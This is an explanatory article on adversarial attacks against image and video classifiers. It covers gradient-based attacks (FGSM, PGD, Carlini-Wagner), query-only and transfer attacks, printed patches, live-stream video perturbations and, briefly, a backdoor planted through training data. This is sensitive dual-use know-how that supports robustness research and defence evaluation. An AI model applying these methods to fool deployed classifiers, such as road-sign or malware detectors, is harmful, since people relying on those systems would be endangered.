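# Adversarial attacks on image, video, malware and health-record models, and why defences are often broken

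## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer while the input keeps its meaning. The altered input is called an adversarial example. For example, an image classifier can label a photograph "ostrich" when people still see a dog in it, and a malware detector can label a program harmless when it can still do its damage. Researchers have built such attacks against models for images, videos, computer programs and patient records. They have also proposed many defences, but stronger attacks broke most of them. Understanding why requires a fairly exact idea of what the attacker may do and what a figure such as "60 per cent robust accuracy" measures.

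### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, usually between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. Software must first convert a program or a patient record into numbers, for example by counting how often certain keywords occur. The model receives only these numbers, which are called features. A neural network computes a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label.

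The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is on one input. Here y is the true label and θ stands for the model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The loss is near zero when the model gives the true label a high probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss over a set of labelled examples:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

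Training usually involves computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, a list with one slope per parameter, and moving each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and changes the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), has one entry per input number, and the entry for xᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as xᵢ increases. Brightening a pixel makes the model's answer worse if its entry is positive, and darkening it does so if the entry is negative. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can compute this gradient with about the same amount of computation.

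### The formal definition and the budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the definition that most of the literature uses. Take a natural input x with true label y, a measure of distance D and a small number ε. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The number ε is the attacker's budget. The definition assumes that a change within the budget never alters the true label, so any change in the model's answer is an error. Some papers also require that the model labelled the original x correctly.

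The distance is nearly always a norm of the perturbation δ = x′ − x, and three norms are common. The table gives all three for two perturbations of an image made up of 3,072 numbers. The first perturbation changes every value by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The second changes a single value from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
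|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (L∞) | the largest change to any one number | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1 |
| L0 | how many numbers changed | 3,072 | 1 |

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows every pixel to change slightly but forbids a large change to any pixel, while an L0 budget of 1 allows a single pixel to change by any amount. L∞ and L2 budgets suit faint changes spread over the whole picture, and L0 budgets suit strong changes to a few pixels. When a very small L∞ change alters a model's output, it is hard to dispute that the model is at fault. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so no sensible classifier should react to them.

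There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label: minimise the L2 norm of δ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with all pixels kept between 0 and 1. Later work mostly fixes the budget and asks for the most damaging perturbation inside it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

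Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, argue that security tests should limit how much an attacker can change an input and look for the most damaging change within that limit. The smallest perturbation that fools a model shows how sensitive the model is, but a real attacker who can change ten features has no reason to stop at three, and will use the whole allowance to make the model confidently wrong.

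Norms match human judgement poorly. A conspicuous sticker on a road sign doesn't change the sign's meaning, but it exceeds any small L∞ budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) therefore also gives a broader definition, in which the attacker may submit any image that people would still give the original label. This is closer to the intended meaning, but nobody can specify exactly which images qualify, whereas a computer can check a norm immediately. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

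### A linear model worked by hand

The arithmetic of a linear model shows how changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Take a model that tells two classes apart by a single score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and answers "class A" when the score is above zero. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is just the list of weights, whatever the input happens to be. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε who wants to lower the score should reduce every input that has a positive weight by ε and increase every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ| to the drop. If the average size of a weight is m, the total is, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed,

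shift = ε × m × n.

With n = 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, the score shifts by about 0.96, ignoring pixels that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further. With 10 inputs and the same weights and ε, it shifts by about 0.003. Each input changes by the same amount in both cases, but the larger model has more inputs, and all the changes push the score in the same direction. Suppose the model converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function, and an image starts with a score of 0.9, or 71 per cent for class A. The attack lowers the score to −0.06, or 48 per cent, and the model's answer changes. In the ten-input model, the score would fall only from 0.9 to 0.897.

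Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attacker's. The two perturbations differ only in direction, which the attacker gets from the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent under an L∞ budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but the images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read the digits easily. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable because these networks also behave largely linearly, which is one of several competing explanations.

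### Threat models

A defender has to specify a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The budget is only one part of it. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, usually only one kind of error matters, because attackers gain when a malicious program passes as benign but rarely when a benign program is flagged as malicious.

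*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model and its parameters, from black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They may know, for instance, how software turns a file into features but not what the model learned from them. Even black-box attackers know something about the system they are attacking. Biggio and Roli remark that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

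Researchers test defences mainly against white-box attackers who also know the defence, although black-box attacks sound more realistic. They do this because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands the white-box attacker also withstands the black-box one, but the reverse is not always true.

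The permitted changes also depend on when the attacker acts. An evasion attack alters inputs after training and exploits errors that a model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training. A backdoor attack alters the training data to plant an error for later use. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American road signs to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on them. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a customer who tested it on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor. A backdoor attacker must influence both the training and the later input, but can choose almost any trigger instead of relying on the model's existing weaknesses, as an evasion attacker must.

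### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

the fraction of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Anyone can estimate clean accuracy by running the model on a few thousand examples and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the worst input in a region that contains far too many inputs to try, and sampling the region at random is nearly useless. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure. Szegedy and colleagues compared random and chosen changes on handwritten digits. A classifier was still right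 51 per cent of the time under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Perturbations of about a sixteenth of that size, computed against the model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Researchers measure robustness by running an attack, which is a search for a bad input, and counting the test inputs that the model still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 90 per cent, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 900. Robust accuracy is then at most 50 per cent. It could be much lower, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for any of the other 500. If a second attack finds them for 150 of those, the upper bound drops to 35 per cent. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, for each image counted, that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. Failed attacks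 can't establish one, however many are run. With proofs for 200 of the images, robust accuracy would be between 20 and 35 per cent.

Papers tend to report a model's accuracy under their own attacks as "robust accuracy", but a high number may reflect either a strong model or a weak attack. Researchers therefore came to demand adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence. Robust accuracy also can't be interpreted without the norm and budget used, and a single budget can mislead because a model may withstand tiny changes but fail against slightly larger ones. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the budget grows, which gives a security evaluation curve. Papers should also report accuracy on clean inputs, because where attacks are rare and do little damage, a defence that lowers clean accuracy by several points may do more harm than good.

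### From spam filters to images

The first adversarial examples, by Biggio and Roli's account, were spam emails, ten years before the discovery of adversarial images in 2013 and 2014, to which many papers date the subject. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which changing a message to evade the filter can make it less useful to the spammer. The spammer stops when this loss exceeds the gain, because an email that no longer sells the product is worthless. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either of two common types of filter. For a spammer who could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam.

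Those filters were linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would do better. One team reported in 2013 that its most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for 0.025 per cent of the files. But that attack was suited to linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; public copy dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient instead and evaded nonlinear detectors as well. The detectors' features were keyword counts. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one may corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only increase the counts, and the budget was the number of added keywords. Five to ten additions almost always defeated a linear detector. An attacker who had only a stand-in model, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well.

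Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", made the same discovery while studying what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected that changing a network's answer would require visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, they found an almost invisible perturbation for each image they tried, on every network. For AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

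The spammer's word limit, the add-only rule for PDF files and the L2 norm for photographs all limit what the attacker may change, and each limit depends on the kind of data. For an image, the attacker may usually shift the pixel values in any way that stays within a norm budget or, in some threat models, add a visible patch that leaves the subject recognisable. For a video, the same limits apply to the frames, and the attacker may perturb all of them or only a few. For a program, the size of the change hardly matters, but the altered file must still run and do what its author built it to do. For a patient record, the altered values must remain medically possible and consistent with one another, and must still describe a patient with the same true condition.

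## How attacks on image classifiers are computed

A white-box attacker uses the gradient to search for an adversarial example, while a black-box attacker has to rely on the target model's outputs or on a different model that behaves similarly.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack uses a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

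x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this is the calculation worked by hand above, and it finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. For a deep network it is only an approximation, but it takes very little computation. It raised the error rate of one undefended network on handwritten digits to 89.4 per cent with a budget of 0.25. Such figures are now only of historical interest, because almost any attack defeats an undefended network.

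FGSM takes a single large step based on a gradient that describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computed it. Further away, the slope can change or even reverse. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the error rate under FGSM stayed between 63 and 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps, so a budget sixteen times as large barely helped the attacker. FGSM does worse still when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested it against an ImageNet network with no limit on the budget. It produced a randomly chosen target label for only 2 per cent of images, compared with 99 per cent for repeated small steps.

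### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, the projection treats each pixel value separately:

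Π(z)ᵢ = min( xᵢ + ε, 1, max(xᵢ − ε, 0, zᵢ) ).

If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back until the difference is exactly ε, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer.

Take a toy model with two pixels, both at 0.50, a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.06. Write u = x₁ − 0.5 and v = x₂ − 0.5 for the changes to the pixels, and let the score for the true label be

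s = 0.45 − 4u − v + 25uv.

The model is right when s is above zero, and the loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises as s falls. The slope of s with respect to the first pixel is −4 + 25v, and with respect to the second it is −1 + 25u. The attacker raises a pixel whose slope is negative and lowers one whose slope is positive.

| Step | Slopes before the step | Point before projection | Point after projection | Score s | Loss |
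|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1 | −4, −1 | (0.56, 0.56) | (0.56, 0.56) | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −2.5, +0.5 | (0.62, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −4, +1.5 | (0.66, 0.44) | (0.60, 0.44) | −0.04 | 0.71 |

The slope for the second pixel reverses after the first step, so PGD starts moving that pixel the other way and crosses the boundary at step 3. FGSM would follow the first gradient to (0.60, 0.60), where the score is 0.20 and the model still classifies the image correctly. A fourth PGD step reaches (0.60, 0.40), where the score is −0.10, the lowest in the permitted square.

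On a real network, a run can stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues therefore start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the run several times. On a digit classifier they had trained on adversarial examples, one run of 40 steps left accuracy at 93.2 per cent, and twenty runs of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3 per cent. A similarly trained network scored 87.3 per cent on clean images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under FGSM and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps of PGD.

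Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on a few images. The runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. A step size that works early in a PGD search is too large near the end, so Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The choice of loss also affects how well an attack works.

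### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. The network first computes a score for each label, called a logit and written Z₁, Z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. When one logit is much larger than the others, the output saturates, meaning that one probability is almost 1, the others are almost 0, and small changes to the image barely affect them.

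Suppose there are two labels and the true label's logit exceeds the other by g. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to g then has size 1/(1 + eᵍ). For g = 5 this is 0.007. For g = 200 it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if an adversarial example is very close. Carlini and Wagner found this problem in defensive distillation, a defence whose training procedure makes the logits very large. On average, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one.

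Their attack works on the logits directly. To obtain a target label t, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The difference inside f is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. Its slope is +1 for the first logit and −1 for the second, however large the difference is, so the attacker can still use the gradient when the probabilities have saturated. The loss stops falling once the target's logit exceeds all the others by κ. With κ = 0 the attack accepts even the smallest margin, while a larger κ makes the model more confident in the wrong label. An attacker who will accept any wrong label instead uses the true label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels.

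The constant c balances the size of the perturbation against the error. The attack tries a series of values to find the smallest one that works. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, it writes the image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions in this scheme. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst, giving perturbations about three times as large as the best loss did. They traced the problem to its slope, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. Their attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on both distilled and ordinary networks. That 100 per cent success rate is now dated, but the margin loss is still widely used.

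It helps even when nothing saturates. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true label, so it can be higher for an image the model classifies correctly than for one it gets wrong because a rival label is more probable. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. The model classified the first correctly, with 30 per cent for the true label and 20 per cent for the strongest rival, and the loss was 1.20. It misclassified the second, with 35 per cent for the true label and 57 per cent for a rival, but the loss was only 1.06. Liu and colleagues found that PGD missed adversarial examples in this way for 1.5 to 3 per cent of images.

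Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every PGD step for 3,000 clothing images per model and reached a compatible result. Two adversarially trained models had very similar average loss curves, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the models more clearly.

### Attacks that only query the model

A score-based attacker can submit images and read the model's scores or probabilities, but not its gradients. Early score-based attacks estimated the gradient by changing the image slightly and recording how the scores changed. Testing one colour value at a time takes 3,072 extra queries per step for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, and more than 150,000 for a 224-by-224 one. Sampling random directions needs fewer queries but gives a noisy estimate.

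Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without the gradient altogether and used random search:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour channel shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random for each colour channel.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin between the true label and its strongest rival has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
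4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

The attack keeps nearly every pixel at the edge of the budget, where successful L∞ perturbations usually lie. Squares suit image networks because they apply small square filters across the picture. With 10,000 queries available, the attack halves the area of the square eight times. If the first square covers 5 per cent of a 224-by-224 image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

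On undefended ImageNet networks with a budget of 0.05, Square Attack took roughly 30 to 200 queries on average when it succeeded. The best earlier score-based attack needed 1.8 to 3 times as many. Square Attack never uses a gradient, so a defence cannot stop it by making gradients useless. In some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, it beat white-box attacks.

A decision-based attacker sees only the final label, which gives no sign of progress until it changes. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, therefore starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as random noise. It moves this image towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. The image ends up close to the original but just across the boundary. This took about 1.2 million queries per image on a large ImageNet network. HopSkipJump,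 a 2019 attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, tests points around the boundary to estimate which way it faces, and needs only thousands or tens of thousands of queries. Even so, withholding scores greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs, though it doesn't make the attack impossible.

### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack can need only one query to the target, because the attacker computes the adversarial image on another model, called a surrogate. The surrogate can be a public model for the same task, or one the attacker trains on similar data or on the target's outputs. The attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack, such as PGD, on the surrogate and submits the resulting image to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task learn similar functions and so make some of the same errors.

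How often it works depends on the resemblance between the two models. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network, which scored 87.3 per cent on clean images, with seven steps of PGD computed on different models:

| Model on which they computed the attack | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A second network trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| The same architecture trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

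Copying the architecture helped little without copying the robust training. The strongest white-box attack isn't always the best for transfer. The Carlini-Wagner loss lowered the target's accuracy to 46.8 per cent when computed on the target itself, but only to 78.7 per cent when computed on the second network. One likely reason is that an image just past the surrogate's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. Carlini and Wagner address this by raising κ, so that the surrogate misclassifies the image by a wide margin.

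Using several surrogates is another remedy. With K of them, the attacker maximises the average loss:

(1/K) · Σₖ Lₖ(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each surrogate's gradient has a part shared by models trained for the same task and a part specific to that network. Averaging the gradients keeps the shared part, while the specific parts tend to cancel. If the specific parts are independent and equal in size, their average over four surrogates is half as large as each one. The perturbation then relies more on weaknesses that the unseen target is likely to share. This matters most for targeted attacks, because two networks may both misclassify an image but give it different wrong labels. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2016) found that targeted examples computed on a single ImageNet network almost never produced the chosen label on another, whereas a large proportion of those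 computed on an ensemble did.

### Universal perturbations and printed patches

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on almost any image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a simple way to compute one by running PGD on the average loss over many images, drawing a fresh batch at each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), using an L∞ limit of 10 brightness steps. On six ImageNet networks, one perturbation per network changed the predicted label of 78 to 94 per cent of images that were not used to compute it.

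A patch attack changes the pixels in a small region by any amount and leaves the rest of the image alone. To make a patch that works in print, the attacker averages the loss over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, a technique called expectation over transformation. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the network VGG16 classified it as "banana" with 97 per cent probability. When they placed their printed sticker beside the banana, the network's output was "toaster" with 99 per cent probability. A single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it showed that an attacker need not edit the image file.

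### Which attacks are strongest

Papers that propose an attack nearly always report that it beats earlier ones, but they test on different models and allow different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100 if, for every image, it matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, plain PGD came fourth, while FGSM scored 62.9 and an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5, both among the five worst results.

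No single attack was best everywhere, which is a reason to combine them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) divided up to 12,000 passes per image among several attacks to come as close as possible to the best known result. The last column of the table gives the attack that received the largest share of passes.

| Norm | Best single attack on CIFAR-10 (score) | Best single attack on ImageNet | Largest share in the 2026 combination |
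|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4) | σ-zero | σ-zero, 71% |
| L1 | PDPGD (93.2) | APGD | APGD variant, 75% |
| L2 | DDN, level with APGD (92.9) | DDN | PDGD, 51% |
| L∞ | APGD, aimed at several labels in turn (97.6) | the same | APGD variant, 63% |

Except for APGD, the attacks in the table look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. DDN lowers its limit on the perturbation's size whenever the current image fools the model and raises it otherwise. PDPGD and its relative PDGD adjust the balance between the perturbation's size and the model's error during the run, whereas Carlini and Wagner started a new run for each value of c. σ-zero replaces the number of changed values, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. Nearly all the leading attacks use only the gradient's direction, not its length, and none of the top-ranked ones keeps a fixed step size.

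Under L1, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, the standard test, on all 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had kept aside. It did so on 12 models under L2 and on 10 under L∞. Most of the L∞ differences were well under one point on the 100-point scale, so APGD, which supplies two of AutoAttack's four attacks, remains hard to beat under L∞.

SDM, a 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, first lowers the probability of the true label, then lowers those of the less likely wrong labels one after another, so that the most likely wrong label gains. Averaged over four defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its success rate was more than four percentage points higher than APGD's. But against one of those defences, PGD succeeded on 48.5 per cent of images, APGD on 49.4, the Carlini-Wagner attack on 53.7 and SDM on 54.4, so the ten-year-old Carlini-Wagner attack already achieved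 most of SDM's gain over APGD. At budgets of 16/255 and above, APGD did slightly better than SDM on CIFAR-10.

The quality of the code can matter more than which of these attacks is used. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9 in AttackBench, while the version in a popular software library scored about 26. By default, the library used five random starts instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a model can appear robust because its testers used a faulty implementation.

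## Attacks on video models, and the defences tried there

A video classifier takes a short clip and returns a label, usually for an action such as bowling or applying make-up. PGD works on a clip as it does on an image, because a clip is also a list of numbers and the attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to them. A clip of 32 colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels has 4,816,896 numbers, 32 times as many as one frame. The extra numbers help a white-box attacker, as in the linear model worked by hand earlier, but hinder a black-box attacker, who has far more directions to explore.

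Video models combine frames in different ways. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes networks with two streams, one for the frames and one for optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. 3D convolutional networks, such as C3D and I3D, instead apply filters that span several frames. Recurrent models such as LRCN run an image network on each frame and then process the results in order. Changing one frame can therefore alter the label of the whole clip. Many actions in standard test sets such as UCF-101 (13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions) and Kinetics-400 (ten-second clips of 400 actions) can also be recognised from a single frame. A cricket pitch, for example, suggests cricket bowling. This probably helps attacks that treat a video as a set of separate images.

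### Perturbing a few frames

The first white-box attack on video models, according to Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, penalised the L2,1 norm of the perturbation:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂,

where δₜ is the change to frame t. Suppose the attacker puts a perturbation of L2 length 1 into a single frame. The penalty is 1. Spreading it evenly over 16 frames gives each frame a length of 1/4, so the L2 norm of the whole clip is still 1, but the penalty rises to 4. The attack therefore concentrates its changes in a few frames.

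Later attacks restrict the changes further. The One Frame Attack perturbs one selected frame. The flickering attack shifts the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount, which takes three numbers per frame (96 for a 32-frame clip) and looks like a change in lighting. These restrictions lower the model's confidence in its wrong answers. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) tested the attacks on four networks. PGD on all frames gave the wrong label an average probability of 92 to 99 per cent, compared with 12 to 73 per cent for the One Frame Attack and 6 to 39 per cent for flickering.

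### Perturbing a live stream

An attacker who has a recorded clip can take hours to compute a perturbation for it. With a live stream, the attacker doesn't know what the next frames will show and has no time to run PGD on them. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, therefore computed a universal perturbation in advance. They trained a generator network to produce a 16-frame perturbation p that minimises

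Σₓ −log(1 − Q(x + p)),

where the sum runs over the training clips and Q is the probability that the C3D classifier gives to the true label.

C3D classifies video in clips of 16 frames, and the attacker can't tell where each clip begins. If the attacker plays p in a loop and a clip starts at the sixth frame of p, the model receives frames 6 to 16 followed by frames 1 to 5. A perturbation optimised only for the original order then loses much of its effect, so Li and colleagues trained p to work for every such rotation. They also trained it to affect only one chosen action, because a stream full of absurd labels would alert the operator.

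The model misclassified the chosen action more than 80 per cent of the time, both on UCF-101 and on a hand-gesture dataset, and still recognised the other actions fairly well. A simpler version, which adds the same perturbation to every frame and so has no timing problem, worked on only some of the videos. The threat model is demanding because the attacker must know the network and its training data and be able to alter the stream before classification, either by intercepting it or through malware already on the system.

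### Reducing the number of queries

A black-box attacker who tests one number at a time needs about 4.8 million queries to estimate a single gradient for the 32-frame clip above. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, published the first black-box attack on video, V-BAD, which avoids this by borrowing directions from image models. The attacker sees only the top label and its probability, and repeats these steps:

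1. Attack public image networks with each frame, to get a starting direction (+1 or −1) for every pixel value.
2. Divide each frame into 64 patches.
3. Query the video model with random combinations of the patches, to estimate how the loss changes along each patch's direction.
4. Scale each patch's direction by this estimate, reversing it where the estimate is negative.
5. Take one PGD step along the result.

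If u⁽ᵐ⁾ is the starting direction in patch m, scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

ĝ = Σₘ (u⁽ᵐ⁾ · ∇ₓL) u⁽ᵐ⁾.

The attacker can't compute the gradient ∇ₓL, but needs only the number in brackets for each patch. A 32-frame clip has 2,048 of these numbers, and V-BAD uses 48 queries per step to estimate them.

The gradient estimate can be very rough. Jiang and colleagues compared directions with the true gradient by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The starting directions, taken from image networks, scored about −0.0003, and the corrected ones scored 0.0047. In 4.8 million dimensions, a random direction would typically score about 0.0005 above or below zero, so over the whole clip the starting directions were no better than chance until the attacker had corrected them patch by patch. Even so, on 20 UCF-101 categories, using directions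 from three image networks instead of random starting directions reduced the average number of queries from about 107,000 to 50,000.

With an L∞ budget of 0.05, V-BAD always caused both I3D and a recurrent model to mislabel clips from three datasets. The average number of queries ranged from 197 to 3,642. Producing a chosen label took 34,000 to 84,000 queries and succeeded for 93 to 100 per cent of clips.

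Wei and colleagues instead reduced the number of pixels to search. They adapted Opt-attack, an image attack that looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. Their version starts with a perturbation equal to the difference between the clean clip and a clip from another class. It removes the perturbation from one frame at a time and checks whether the model still misclassifies the clip, which identifies the frames that matter least. It also limits the perturbation to salient regions, usually the foreground. The table gives the median number of queries on UCF-101, where every attack eventually succeeded.

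| Model and goal | All frames | Key frames | Key frames and salient regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, any wrong label | 17,998 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| LRCN, any wrong label | 12,360 | 14,714 | 8,422 |
| C3D, chosen label | 207,945 | 313,229 | 167,217 |
| LRCN, chosen label | 445,279 | 566,719 | 399,655 |

Most of the saving in queries came from altering only the salient regions. Selecting key frames without also limiting the regions increased the number of queries in three of the four cases, because finding those frames takes queries too (about 40 per cent of the total when the attacker wanted a specific label). On C3D, when any wrong label would do, the average change per pixel value fell from 4.3 to 3.0 brightness steps over the whole clip but rose to 5.5 within the altered regions. When the attacker wanted a specific label, the average change was 10.9 steps over the whole clip and 15.5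 within the altered regions.

These counts look worse than V-BAD's, but V-BAD stops at its first success within a fixed budget, while Opt-attack keeps looking for a smaller perturbation. Both sets of results are now dated, since they come from 16- to 64-frame clips and models from before 2020.

### Comments laid over the picture

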